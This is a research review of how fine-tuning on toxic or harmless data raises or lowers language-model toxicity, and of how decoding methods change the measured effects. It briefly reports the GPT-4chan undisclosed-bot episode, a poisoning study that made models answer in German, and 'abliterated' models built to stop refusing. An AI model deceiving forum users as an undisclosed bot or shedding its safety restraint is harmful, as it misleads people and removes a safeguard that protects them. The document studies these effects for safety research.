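Newer base models start close to the same limit. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tend to mirror the tone of the prompt, and that their rate of toxic replies to toxic input sometimes exceeds 98%. An experiment that fine-tuned either model on toxic text and tested it only on toxic prompts could find almost no effect, even if the training had made the model more toxic. Testing on non-toxic prompts, or using a measure based on single outputs, would be more sensitive.

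### The model still writes normal English

A model can also score as toxic because training has damaged it and it now repeats a few rude words. Gehman and colleagues checked for this damage by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on WebText documents that GPT-2 had not trained on. A perplexity of 18 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 18 equally likely tokens.

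| Test text | Original | Toxic copy | Clean copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 18.04 | 18.53 | 18.57 |
| Non-toxic documents only | 20.25 | 20.78 | 20.79 |

The toxic copy's perplexity on ordinary web text rose by less than 3%, so it still predicted that text almost as well as before. On non-toxic documents, its perplexity was within 0.01 of the clean copy's. The small rise in perplexity seems to come from training further on any narrow selection of text, toxic or clean.

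A developer who checks only perplexity would therefore not notice that one copy is far more likely than the other to write something toxic. General ability tests can be just as uninformative. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) varied the toxic share of the pretraining data, and accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU was 31.2% with no toxic data and 32.8% with 20%.

### Toxic comments in place of toxic web pages

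Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, did something similar to the toxic run for a different purpose. They wanted to make GPT-2 less toxic by finding how toxic fine-tuning changes its weights and then applying the opposite change. They first had to train toxic models, and they reported how toxic those were.

The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on reader comments from news sites, taken from the Civil Comments dataset. They used only comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, meaning that more than 80% of human annotators had called the comment toxic. Training ran for five passes, with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00001. Each model then wrote 1,000 texts that began "I don't care if this is controversial", and Detoxify scored their toxicity.

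| Model | Toxic outputs before | Toxic outputs after | Mean score before | Mean score after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.7% | 62.9% | 0.04 | 0.61 | 25.2 | 28.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.3% | 54.5% | 0.06 | 0.54 | 18.5 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 57% | 0.06 | 0.56 | 16.4 | 16.6 |

These are rates for single outputs, so they need no conversion. The increase of 50 to 59 points is several times the roughly 8 points that Gehman and colleagues' figures imply for unprompted text. Several differences between the experiments could contribute. A comment that more than 80% of annotators called toxic is a purer example of toxic text than a web page that scores 0.59, and comments are short, so the insult comes early. The fixed opening also suggests that something offensive will follow, but it does not explain the high rates by itself, because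 the original models produced toxic text only about 4% of the time after the same opening. Ilharco and colleagues also saw qualitatively similar results with other prompts in early experiments.

At the same rates, GPT-2 Small's figure over 25 draws would have risen by only 39 points, from about 61% to almost 100%.

Using human labels to select the training comments here removes some, but not all, of the circularity in Gehman and colleagues' design. Jigsaw used Civil Comments for one of its public competitions, so Detoxify may have been trained on some of the same comments. Even so, errors by Detoxify are unlikely to account for a rise from 4% to 63%.

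### Toxic text that the model wrote itself

Toxic training text can come from a language model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on 130,000 documents written by GPT-2 Large, stopping when the loss no longer improved. The documents were continuations of the 5,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, generated under many decoding settings.

Xu and colleagues tested the new model on harmless story requests, such as "Write a happy story about a dog", and generated continuations of up to 200 tokens. Under pure sampling at a temperature of 1, its mean toxicity was 0.592. They describe this as clearly higher than the toxicity of the original GPT-2, which they show only in a graph. The closest baseline they give as a number is for GPT-2 Large on the same prompts with top-$k$ sampling, which had a mean toxicity between 0.206 and 0.216 depending on $k$.

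That suggests a rise of nearly 0.4, but the comparison is loose because it compares a small model with a large one and pure sampling with top-k. Xu and colleagues found that toxicity on story prompts rose once sampling included the least likely tokens, so the baseline under pure sampling is probably somewhat higher than 0.21 and the rise somewhat smaller. The fine-tuned model was still far more toxic than GPT-2's original training data, WebText, where passages of the same maximum length averaged 0.133.

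When GPT-2 Large continued some of the most toxic prompts available with top-k sampling, its mean toxicity was between 0.470 and 0.492. After fine-tuning on those continuations, the small model wrote even more toxic text in response to harmless story prompts. The original GPT-2 could already write this way, but did so mainly when the prompt was toxic. Fine-tuning seems to have made the toxic style the small model's usual one.

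### GPT-4chan

The best-known public example, GPT-4chan, is larger than any of these models. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, released it in June 2022. It is based on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. According to *Automated Trolling*, a case study of the episode, Kilcher fine-tuned it on a public dataset of more than 134 million posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan that is notorious for racist and extremist content. Kilcher called the result "good, in a terrible sense", because it reproduced the board's mix of offensiveness, nihilism and trolling so well.

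Kilcher then used the model to run bots that posted on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots. They wrote around 15,000 posts, more than a tenth of everything on the board that day by Kilcher's count, and most users did not realise that a machine had written them. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, first restricted access to it and then disabled downloads.

This is weak evidence of how much fine-tuning increased the model's toxicity. The bots were replying to threads on /pol/, so their prompts were often already hostile, and the original GPT-J would probably have picked up some of that tone too. To separate the effect of the training from that of the threads, both models would have to answer the same posts with the same decoding method, and each reply would need a toxicity score. The episode does show that a model with 6 billion parameters can learn the style well enough to pass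 among the people who wrote its training data.

Kilcher also reported that GPT-4chan unexpectedly beat GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test in which the wrong answers mimic popular misconceptions. Fortune (2022) cites Kilcher's claim that the model did "significantly better" than similar ones, while The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, describes it as slightly ahead. Models taking the test pick the most truthful answer from a list, so it does not measure whether the text they write freely is true or civil. Kilcher conceded that the result might reflect flaws in the benchmark. Like perplexity, another standard measure, which barely changed in the toxic GPT-2, TruthfulQA did not detect a change that any reader would notice.

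### Does the size of the model matter?

Before fine-tuning, model size makes little difference to toxicity. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) tested five models pretrained on the same data, generating 25 continuations for each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Parameters | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Perplexity |
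|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 0.48 | 0.88 | 17.76 |
| 357 million | 0.49 | 0.90 | 13.18 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.51 | 0.90 | 10.18 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.50 | 0.89 | 7.86 |
| 530 billion | 0.51 | 0.88 | 6.27 |

The largest model has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as the smallest and predicts text far better, but their toxicity figures differ by no more than three points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the toxicity comes from the training data, not model size. Gehman and colleagues also found nearly equal figures for GPT-2 Small and Medium when the models were prompted. Without a prompt, the toxicity probability was 0.45 for Medium and 0.33 for Small, or about 2.4% and 1.6% per continuation.

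The table from Ilharco and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether larger models change more when they train on toxic text. The share of toxic outputs rose by 59 percentage points in GPT-2 Small, 50 in Medium and 52 in Large, with no steady trend by size. With 1,000 outputs per model, sampling error on each rate is about 1.6 points, so the gap between Small and the other two is probably not due to which outputs were sampled. But the table gives only one fine-tuned model per size, and a second training run could have come out differently. Perplexity rose less as size increased, by 12% in Small, 9% in Medium and 1% in Large, so Large became about as toxic as the others with much less damage to its general language ability.

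Experiments that fine-tune models on harmless text have had conflicting results. Wang and colleagues found that larger models are harder to detoxify. When they trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model on the cleanest part of a web corpus, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.51 to 0.33. Gehman and colleagues fine-tuned a model about a tenth of the size on harmless text, and its probability fell from 0.48 to 0.23. This comparison fits Wang and colleagues' conclusion, although the two experiments differ in more than model size.

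Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters on 80 questions with carefully written answers, making two passes over the data. Fine-tuning changed toxicity scores and human ratings most in the largest models. The largest original model had the highest mean toxicity score of all, and its fine-tuned version had the lowest.

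The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Solaiman and Dennison tested their models on questions about sensitive topics, in the same question-and-answer format as the training examples. A large model is good at inferring from a few examples what kind of answer to give. Wang and colleagues tested whether training on clean documents would change how a model continues sentences from the web, including ones that lead towards an insult. If the same distinction holds for toxic text, a large model might learn to answer abusively from very few examples, while its continuations of ordinary web text change more slowly. None of these experiments tests that directly.

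### Newer small models

GPT-2 is now an old model, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Gehman and colleagues' toxic and clean training on a current one. Surana and colleagues replicated a related method in 2026, again with GPT-2 Small. They took a copy that other researchers had fine-tuned on toxic comments and steered the original model away from words that the toxic copy preferred. They measured the original model with and without this steering, but did not measure the toxic copy by itself.

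Researchers still train current models on toxic text, usually as a step towards making a model safer. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) fine-tunes Llama-2-7B on toxic data to find how its weights change, then subtracts the part of the change specific to toxicity. This refines Ilharco and colleagues' method. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) adds toxic Reddit documents to the training data of OLMo 1B to test whether a model can learn to recognise such text without learning to write it.

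Many people now fine-tune a model that has already been instruction-tuned. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* found that the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B still gave some toxic replies, but much less often than the base versions. Because such a model starts further below the maximum toxicity score, its measured toxicity on toxic prompts could rise by far more than the 8 points that Gehman and colleagues recorded for GPT-2. The actual rise depends on how easily training on toxic text undoes the model's earlier training to avoid it.

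## Is the toxic text the cause, and how much of it does it take?

For base models, toxic text appears to be the cause. In the best-controlled experiment, researchers replaced about 5% of the last 4 billion tokens of a small model's pretraining with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. The model became significantly more toxic than a copy that saw only harmless Reddit sentences, although less than 1% of its training tokens were clearly toxic. Results for instruction-tuned models are harder to interpret, because training on harmless data can also make them more toxic. In one case, this raised the share of toxic outputs from 1.1% to 8.8%.

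When a model becomes more toxic after training on toxic text, it may have learned the toxic wording itself, or it may have learned the style of a new domain. People argue and swear more on a forum than in an encyclopedia, so a model that picks up a forum's style could become ruder even if its training data contained no insults. Further training of any kind may also have weakened something the model had learned earlier.

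Gehman and colleagues' clean copy of GPT-2 is evidence against this last explanation for base models. They trained it on as many extra documents as the toxic copy, and it became less toxic. But web pages full of insults usually differ from very clean ones in subject and style too, so a change of domain could still have contributed to the toxic copy's increase in toxicity.

### Toxic Reddit documents in OLMo's training

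*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, by Ryan Wang, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues, tests these explanations on OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers published its training data and copies of its weights saved during training. The researchers started from one of the last copies and ran the final 1,020 training steps, about 4 billion tokens, with the original settings. OLMo suits the question because the developers of its training corpus, Dolma, had filtered it strictly for toxicity, so the model had seen little toxic text before.

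The researchers replaced randomly chosen Dolma documents with Reddit documents from March to December 2023 that had failed Dolma's filter. These came to about 212 million tokens. A toxicity classifier then scored each sentence separately:

| Reddit sentences | Classifier score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | below 0.0001 | 97 million |
| Possibly toxic | 0.0001 to 0.99 | 81 million |
| Definitely toxic | above 0.99 | 34 million |

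Nearly half of the text in these documents counted as harmless. The definitely toxic sentences made up 16% of the Reddit text and 0.85% of the 4 billion tokens.

A control model finished its training on the original Dolma documents. A "low-risk" model received only the non-toxic Reddit sentences in addition to Dolma text, while a "toxic" model trained normally on the full Reddit documents. The researchers trained the low-risk and toxic models three times each, using different Reddit documents and a different order each time. Each model then continued 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts under greedy decoding, and Perspective scored the continuations.

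The toxic model's continuations were significantly more toxic than those of any other model, and the control's were the least toxic. The scores appear only in a graph, with 95% confidence intervals, so the experiment is better evidence of what caused the rise than of how large it was.

Further training alone cannot explain the gap, because the control was trained for the same number of steps. The change of domain does not explain it either. On unseen, non-toxic Reddit documents, perplexity was 18.78 for the control, 17.41 for the toxic model and 17.19 for the low-risk model. The low-risk model had therefore learned ordinary Reddit writing slightly better than the toxic model, from less than half as much Reddit text, but its continuations were significantly less toxic. The Reddit domain may still have added a little toxicity, since the control's continuations were the least toxic of all.

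### Masking or penalising the toxic tokens

Ryan Wang and colleagues also trained two models on the full Reddit documents with a different loss. The masked loss uses the same kind of mask as supervised fine-tuning, with $m_t$ set to 0 for tokens in possibly or definitely toxic sentences and 1 for all others. The toxic tokens stay in the model's context, but the loss does not train the model to predict them.

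The unlikelihood loss actively discourages toxic tokens. For each token in a definitely toxic sentence, it replaces the usual $-\log P$ with

$$-\log\big(1 - P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

A toxic token adds about 2.3 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.9, and about 0.05 if the model gave it probability 0.05. The derivative of the loss with respect to the token's logit is $P$, where ordinary training gives $P - 1$. Each step therefore pushes the logit down instead of up, and the push is strongest for the tokens the model was most likely to write.

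The five models differ only in how they treat the three groups of Reddit sentences:

| Model | Not toxic | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | absent | absent | absent |
| Low-risk | learned | absent | absent |
| Toxic | learned | learned | learned |
| Masked loss | learned | context only | context only |
| Unlikelihood loss | learned | learned | penalised |

Both of the new models generated significantly less toxic text than the toxic model. The model with the masked loss was given the same kind and amount of Reddit text as the toxic model, and differed only in that its loss left out 115 million of the tokens. Having toxic text in the input is therefore not enough to produce the full rise in toxicity, most of which seems to come from training the model to predict such text.

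The "possibly toxic" group is very broad and probably includes many harmless sentences, so the masked model also missed some training on ordinary Reddit writing. The unlikelihood model trained normally on that group. It differed from the toxic model only in how it treated the 34 million definitely toxic tokens, yet it was still less toxic. But a penalty might also cancel toxicity that a model has learned from other sentences, which a mask would not do.

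The penalty in the unlikelihood loss made the model worse at predicting non-toxic Reddit documents, perhaps because it drove the model away from Reddit's style in general. Perplexity on these documents was 17.91 with the unlikelihood loss and 17.14 with the masked loss. Neither loss harmed prediction of ordinary text, as all four models trained on Reddit text had a perplexity of 10.82 or 10.83 on unseen Dolma documents.

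The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise toxicity. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations of 8,000 reader comments and tested it on 2,000 others. The masked and unlikelihood models did better than the toxic model, but training on the harmless Reddit sentences alone brought no improvement. A model can apparently learn much about toxic text from the loss on the harmless words around it.

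Finally, the researchers instruction-tuned every model with one pass over 150,000 examples from Tulu V2, a public collection of requests and answers. Recognition improved in all of them. Still, no other model beat either the masked or the unlikelihood model on both recognition and toxicity of output, so the treatment of about 115 million tokens in pretraining still made a difference after instruction tuning. But this round of supervised training was short, and longer training aimed at harmlessness might have reduced the differences further.

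### Removing toxic documents from one corpus

Another way to hold the domain fixed is to remove the toxic documents from a single corpus. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch with four passes over one billion tokens of OpenWebText. They also trained the same models on a version of this corpus in which clean text replaced every document that scored above 0.25 on Detoxify. They then generated 25 continuations per prompt with nucleus sampling.

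Without the toxic documents, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's toxicity probability fell from 0.335 to 0.201 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.848 to 0.513 on toxic ones. Llama-3.2-1B, trained from scratch in the same way, showed similar falls. The amount of training was the same with and without these documents, which again suggests that the toxic text is a cause.

Detoxify both selected the documents and scored the output, which could exaggerate the effect. When Coalson and colleagues rescored the Pythia continuations with a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity, the probability over all prompts fell from 0.563 to 0.410, compared with a fall from 0.591 to 0.357 under Detoxify. Some of the apparent benefit may be specific to Detoxify, although the fall could also be smaller because implicit toxicity is harder for a filter to remove.

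After filtering, more than half of the toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation. Documents below the threshold can contain an occasional insult, and a model can also continue a toxic prompt in the same tone. Documents that are obviously toxic are therefore an important source of toxicity, but not the only one.

Coalson and colleagues also trained finished models further on up to 800 million tokens of OpenWebText. They first estimated how much each training token contributed to toxic output, then penalised the model for predicting the tokens that contributed most, up to 2% of the total. Expected maximum toxicity fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value. About 400 million tokens were enough for a substantial reduction, and perplexity rose by no more than 0.5%. Further training on a corpus that contains toxic text can therefore make a base model much less toxic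 if the loss penalises the model for predicting a small share of the tokens.

### How the amount matters

To test the effect of the amount of toxic text, Ryan Wang and colleagues ran a shorter experiment, training OLMo 1B on one billion tokens in total. The table shows the amounts of toxic Reddit text they used. Its last column is an estimate of how much of that text was definitely toxic, assuming the same mix of sentences as in the main experiment.

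| Toxic Reddit text | Share of training tokens | Definitely toxic (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million tokens | 2% | 3 million tokens |
| 40 million tokens | 4% | 6 million tokens |
| 80 million tokens | 8% | 13 million tokens |
| 160 million tokens | 16% | 26 million tokens |
| 320 million tokens | 32% | 51 million tokens |

Normal training on more toxic text led to more toxic output. Training with the masked loss led to a much smaller increase. With both methods, the models recognized toxic comments better as the amount of toxic text grew. The scores again appear only in a graph, and the researchers trained each version just once. This is enough to support a general upward trend, but not to establish its exact shape, such as whether the rise levels off at larger amounts. Nor is it enough to call any amount safe. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* likewise found that toxicity rose in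 models pretrained from scratch as the share of data from 4chan went from 0 to 20%.

Since the total was always one billion tokens, the number of toxic tokens and their share of the training data rose together, but the two could matter for different reasons. Each toxic token pushes the model slightly towards toxic wording, so the number should matter a great deal in a short training run. If training continues long enough, the model's probabilities approach the frequencies in the mixture, so the share determines the level of toxicity the model approaches.

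Take a made-up context that is equally common in toxic and ordinary documents. Suppose an insult follows it 20% of the time in the toxic documents and 1% of the time in the others. If 5% of the documents are toxic, the probability that minimises the loss is

$$0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0195$$

or about 2%, however many documents there are. If all of them are toxic, it is 20%. Real contexts usually give some clue to their source, so a model trained on the mixture could write insults often after a Reddit-like prompt and rarely after an encyclopedic one.

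Research on another behaviour suggests the relationship can be less regular than this. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it on mixtures of clean examples and poisoned ones meant to make the models answer in German. The rate of German answers first rose and then fell as the poisoned share grew in a training set of fixed size. At a given share, the rate also depended on the size of the set. Qwen3-8B answered in German at most 4% of the time after training on 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones.

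Toxicity probably does not collapse in the same way at high shares of toxic text, since GPT-2 became far more toxic after training almost exclusively on such text. But the German results are a reason not to assume that toxicity rises linearly between the 5% share used by Ryan Wang and colleagues and the nearly 100% used by Gehman and colleagues. The two experiments also differ in model, training length, decoding method and measure.

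### Harmless data can raise toxicity too

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on Dolly, a Databricks dataset of about 15,000 requests and answers for tasks such as question answering and summarisation. The dataset is not intentionally toxic. The researchers used LoRA and made one pass over the data on a single modest GPU in Google Colab.

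They tested the models on 2,400 prompts: 1,000 chosen at random from RealToxicityPrompts, another 1,000 from the same dataset with a "severe toxicity" score above 0.75, and 400 about race, gender, age and religion. Each model wrote up to 50 tokens per prompt at temperature 0 (in effect, greedy decoding). A hate-speech classifier flagged outputs that scored above 0.5. The classifier is designed to detect abuse of groups, a narrower target than Perspective's, so the rates are not comparable with those for GPT-2.

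| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Instruction tuning had lowered toxicity in all four models for which a base version exists. Fine-tuning on Dolly then raised it in five of the six models, by 2.5 to 7.7 points. Toxicity fell slightly in the sixth, Llama-2-7B, but this could be due to chance. Most of the toxic outputs followed the severe prompts, but toxicity rose on other prompts too. On the random prompts, Gemma-2B's rate rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, compared with 1.3% for its base version.

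Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their earlier safety training or learned from patterns in Dolly. Forgetting should return the models to the toxicity of their base versions, whereas learning from Dolly should bring them all towards a similar rate. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B fit the first prediction well, ending within 0.6 points of their base versions, but Gemma-2B fits it badly, ending 3.8 points above. The models also became more alike, with rates ranging from 0.6% to 6.3% before Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it. But the base versions had fairly similar rates, so forgetting could produce that too.

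Even the form of harmless data can affect a model's toxicity. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) altered the instructions in the training data, for example by removing common words or shuffling the word order. Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters became less toxic on the ToxiGen test when all the instructions were altered, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did better with the original instructions.

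### Models that other people have fine-tuned

A user who downloads a fine-tuned model usually knows less about its training than these researchers did. There are many such models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models on Hugging Face whose pages describe them as derived from four small models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

Hawkins and colleagues tested two popular community versions of each of their six instruction-tuned models. Eight of the twelve versions were more toxic than the model they came from, and the other four were less toxic by at most 0.3 percentage points. The biggest rise was in a version of Phi-3-mini, from 3.5% to 10.0%.

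A model's purpose did not reliably predict its toxicity. An "uncensored" version of Llama-2-7B had a toxicity rate of 10.0%, up from 6.3% for the original. The rate for Gemma-2-2B went from 0.6% to 0.8% in an "abliterated" version, whose maker had also tried to stop it refusing requests. On the severe prompts, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.2% to 10.2% in a version adapted to Chinese and fell to 5.7% in one adapted to German.

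These results show what users may encounter but not what causes it, because the training data and methods were often unknown. None of the community models came with published safety results, so a user would have had to test them to discover the change.

### Losing restraint and learning toxic wording

A base model can have a tendency to write toxic text that instruction tuning later suppresses. Let $b$ be the base model's toxic rate and $\rho$ the share of it that instruction tuning removes. The resulting rate is

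$$\text{Tox} = b(1 - \rho)$$

Training on toxic text can raise $b$. Harmless fine-tuning can also lower $\rho$ without teaching the model any new insults. Instruction tuning lowered Gemma-2-2B's rate by about 91% from the base rate, but after fine-tuning on Dolly, the rate was only about 9% below the base rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction shrank from 47% to 6%.

If this were the whole explanation, harmless data could never make a model more toxic than its base version. Gemma-2B did become more toxic than its base, so something else must also have changed in it, or its result was partly an accident of a single training run. The formula also only summarizes the rates, and does not identify what the restraint consists of. Removing refusals barely changed Gemma-2-2B's toxicity, while fine-tuning on Dolly raised it tenfold. The model's restraint when continuing a sentence may therefore be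 largely separate from its habit of refusing requests.

Studies of the internals of such models have mostly looked at requests for harmful help. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on harmless data and compared its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) before and after. After fine-tuning, the activations still clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the model could still detect harm, but they pointed considerably more strongly towards complying with requests.

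An experiment in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also suggests that the harmful answers come from abilities the model already had. After one pass over Dolly, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.300 on a set of harmful requests. The researchers then gave the same training to a copy from which they had first removed weights involved in producing harmful responses, and it scored 0.036. If Dolly had taught the model to produce harmful answers from scratch, one would expect it to have taught the altered copy too. The same removal gave less protection in two larger Qwen models, where it cut the score by 59% and 32%.

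Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, asked whether the damage comes from the new data or from fine-tuning itself. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on Alpaca, another general instruction dataset, after removing all examples about safety. Both models then fulfilled many more of the 440 unsafe requests in a standard test. The increase was far smaller when Llama trained on its own answers to the same harmless questions. The main cause was therefore the content or format of the new answers, not the further training itself.

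The rise in this experiment may not be due only to a loss of restraint. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but they link to the base versions. A base model often fails to carry out a request because it has not learned to follow instructions, and training on Dolly or Alpaca teaches it to do so.

A model can also carry out more harmful requests without writing much more toxic text. Fraser and colleagues used Perspective to score the models' responses to requests for hate speech that they had not refused. As training on Dolly continued, mean and maximum toxicity rose clearly in Mistral. Mean toxicity changed much less in Llama, although Llama was fulfilling more unsafe requests. When asked for insults to use at a family dinner, both models gave responses that counted as fulfilling the request, but Llama's was a mild remark about the economy that scored 0.040, and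 Mistral's was a list of abuse that scored 0.899.

Removing documents with insults from the training data can stop a base model from learning the insults. It protects much less against a loss of restraint, because the examples responsible may contain nothing offensive. According to Zhang and colleagues, ordinary toxicity filters miss these examples, and open-ended questions with long answers are the most likely to do damage.

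It also matters for measuring the fine-tuning effect. With an instruction-tuned model, a comparison of toxicity before and after training on toxic text mixes the two causes. A better estimate of what the toxic wording contributes is

$$\text{Tox}(\theta_{\text{toxic}}, d) - \text{Tox}(\theta_{\text{harmless}}, d)$$

where both models start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps on data of the same format, one toxic and one harmless. Suppose that toxic fine-tuning raised Gemma-2B's rate from 1.1% to 12%. That would look like an effect of almost 11 points, but Dolly alone took the model to 8.8%, so the toxic wording might account for only about 3 of them. Each version would need several training runs. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on Dolly with five random seeds, the share of unsafe requests that it fulfilled after four passes ranged from 73% to 82%.

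## How does each decoding method turn changed probabilities into text?

Fine-tuning on toxic text can make toxic words much more probable without changing a model's greedy output, because greedy decoding picks a toxic token only when it is the most probable one. Sampling produces toxic tokens more often whenever their total probability rises. Beam search selects a toxic phrase when the phrase as a whole becomes more probable than its neutral competitors.

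### A worked example

Suppose a model can continue a prompt with one of three neutral tokens, A, B and C, or one of two toxic tokens, X and Y. The probabilities are invented.

| | A | B | C | X (toxic) | Y (toxic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The chance that the next token is toxic then depends on the decoding method:

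| Decoding method | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Plain sampling | 8% | 30% | 22 points |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1% | 21% | 20 points |
| Temperature 2 | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0% | 24% | 24 points |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0% | 35% | 35 points |

The model changes in the same way in every row, but the measured effect of fine-tuning at this position ranges from 0 to 35 points.

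### Sampling follows the total probability

Under plain sampling, the chance of picking a toxic token is the sum of the toxic tokens' probabilities. If a hundred insults have a combined probability of 30%, the chance of picking one of them is the same as if a single insult had a probability of 30%.

Plain sampling keeps the proportions that a model has learned, while always picking the most probable answer exaggerates them. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates this with pictures of health workers in which nurses outnumber doctors two to one and the two look alike. A program that labels in proportion to the data calls two-thirds of the workers nurses, but one that always gives the most probable label calls them all nurses. The paper also cites a real dataset in which annotators had labelled the people in 67% of cooking images as female. A classifier trained on that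 dataset labelled them as female in 84%.

Temperature changes the proportions. Hewitt, in *Generation Algorithms*, writes it as an exponent, which is equivalent to dividing the logits:

$$\pi_T(v) = \frac{\pi(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u \pi(u)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability before rescaling. Before fine-tuning, X is one-tenth as probable as A, and squaring makes it one-hundredth as probable. After fine-tuning, X is 0.55 times as probable as A, and squaring only lowers that ratio to 0.30. A low temperature therefore makes toxic tokens much less likely to be selected while they are rare, but has much less effect once their probabilities are close to the highest. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead. It gives the most toxic output before fine-tuning but the smallest rise of any sampling method in the table, because the toxic tokens already had a good chance of selection.

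### Truncation adds a cut-off

Before fine-tuning, the probabilities of A, B and C add up to 0.92, so a nucleus with $p = 0.9$ leaves out X. After fine-tuning, only A is more likely than X. The nucleus now contains A, X, B and C but still excludes Y, and rescaling raises X's probability from 0.22 to 0.22/0.92, or 24%.

With a slightly different setting, $p = 0.95$, X would already have been in the nucleus before fine-tuning. The baseline toxic rate would then have been 5%, and fine-tuning would have raised it to 30%.

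Nucleus sampling can't stray far from plain sampling at a single step. If the toxic tokens have a total probability $q$, the toxic rate under nucleus sampling lies between

$$\frac{q - (1-p)}{p} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{q}{p}$$

with zero and one as outer limits. For $q = 0.30$ and $p = 0.9$, that means between 22% and 33%. The difference matters most when toxic tokens are rare. A toxic token with a probability of 1% at every step has an 18% chance of turning up somewhere in 20 tokens of plain sampling. If it is always outside the nucleus, it never turns up.

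Top-k sampling has no comparable limit, because the total probability of the top $k$ tokens varies from one position to the next. Holtzman and colleagues point out that rescaling raises the probability of every token that is kept, including unsuitable ones. In the example, toxicity rises by 35 points for $k = 2$, 27 for $k = 3$, 19 for $k = 4$ and 22 for $k = 5$, which is plain sampling here. Fine-tuning has its largest apparent effect at $k = 2$ because X replaces B in the set and shares the probability only with A.

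### Greedy decoding has a threshold

By the softmax formula, the gap between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$z_A - z_X = \ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(X)}$$

Fine-tuning narrows the gap between A and X from 2.3 to 0.6. A is still more probable, so greedy decoding selects it every time, as before.

If further training keeps moving all five probabilities at the same relative rates, X overtakes A when the shift reaches about 1.7 times the one in the example, with both tokens at 0.33. At that point, greedy decoding jumps from 0% to 100% toxic, while plain sampling has risen steadily to about 45%. Very close to the threshold, even rounding can decide which token greedy decoding picks. Hewitt notes that tiny numerical differences between runs on large systems can change the output of methods that should always give the same text.

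The top-ranked token also depends on how the other tokens divide the remaining probability. If ten insults have 6% each and one neutral word has 20%, greedy decoding picks the neutral word, although toxic words have 60% in total. If one insult has 12% and many neutral words have less than 5% each, greedy decoding picks the insult every time and plain sampling picks it 12% of the time.

Greedy decoding is the default in the widely used Transformers software library, according to Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*. A researcher who fine-tunes a model and tries a few prompts with the default settings could therefore see no change in its output, even if fine-tuning has made insults much more probable.

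Research on unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain information, has found changes that greedy decoding does not reveal. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) sampled 1,024 answers to one question from each of several models. Some pairs of models had identical scores under greedy decoding but substantially different distributions of sampled answers.

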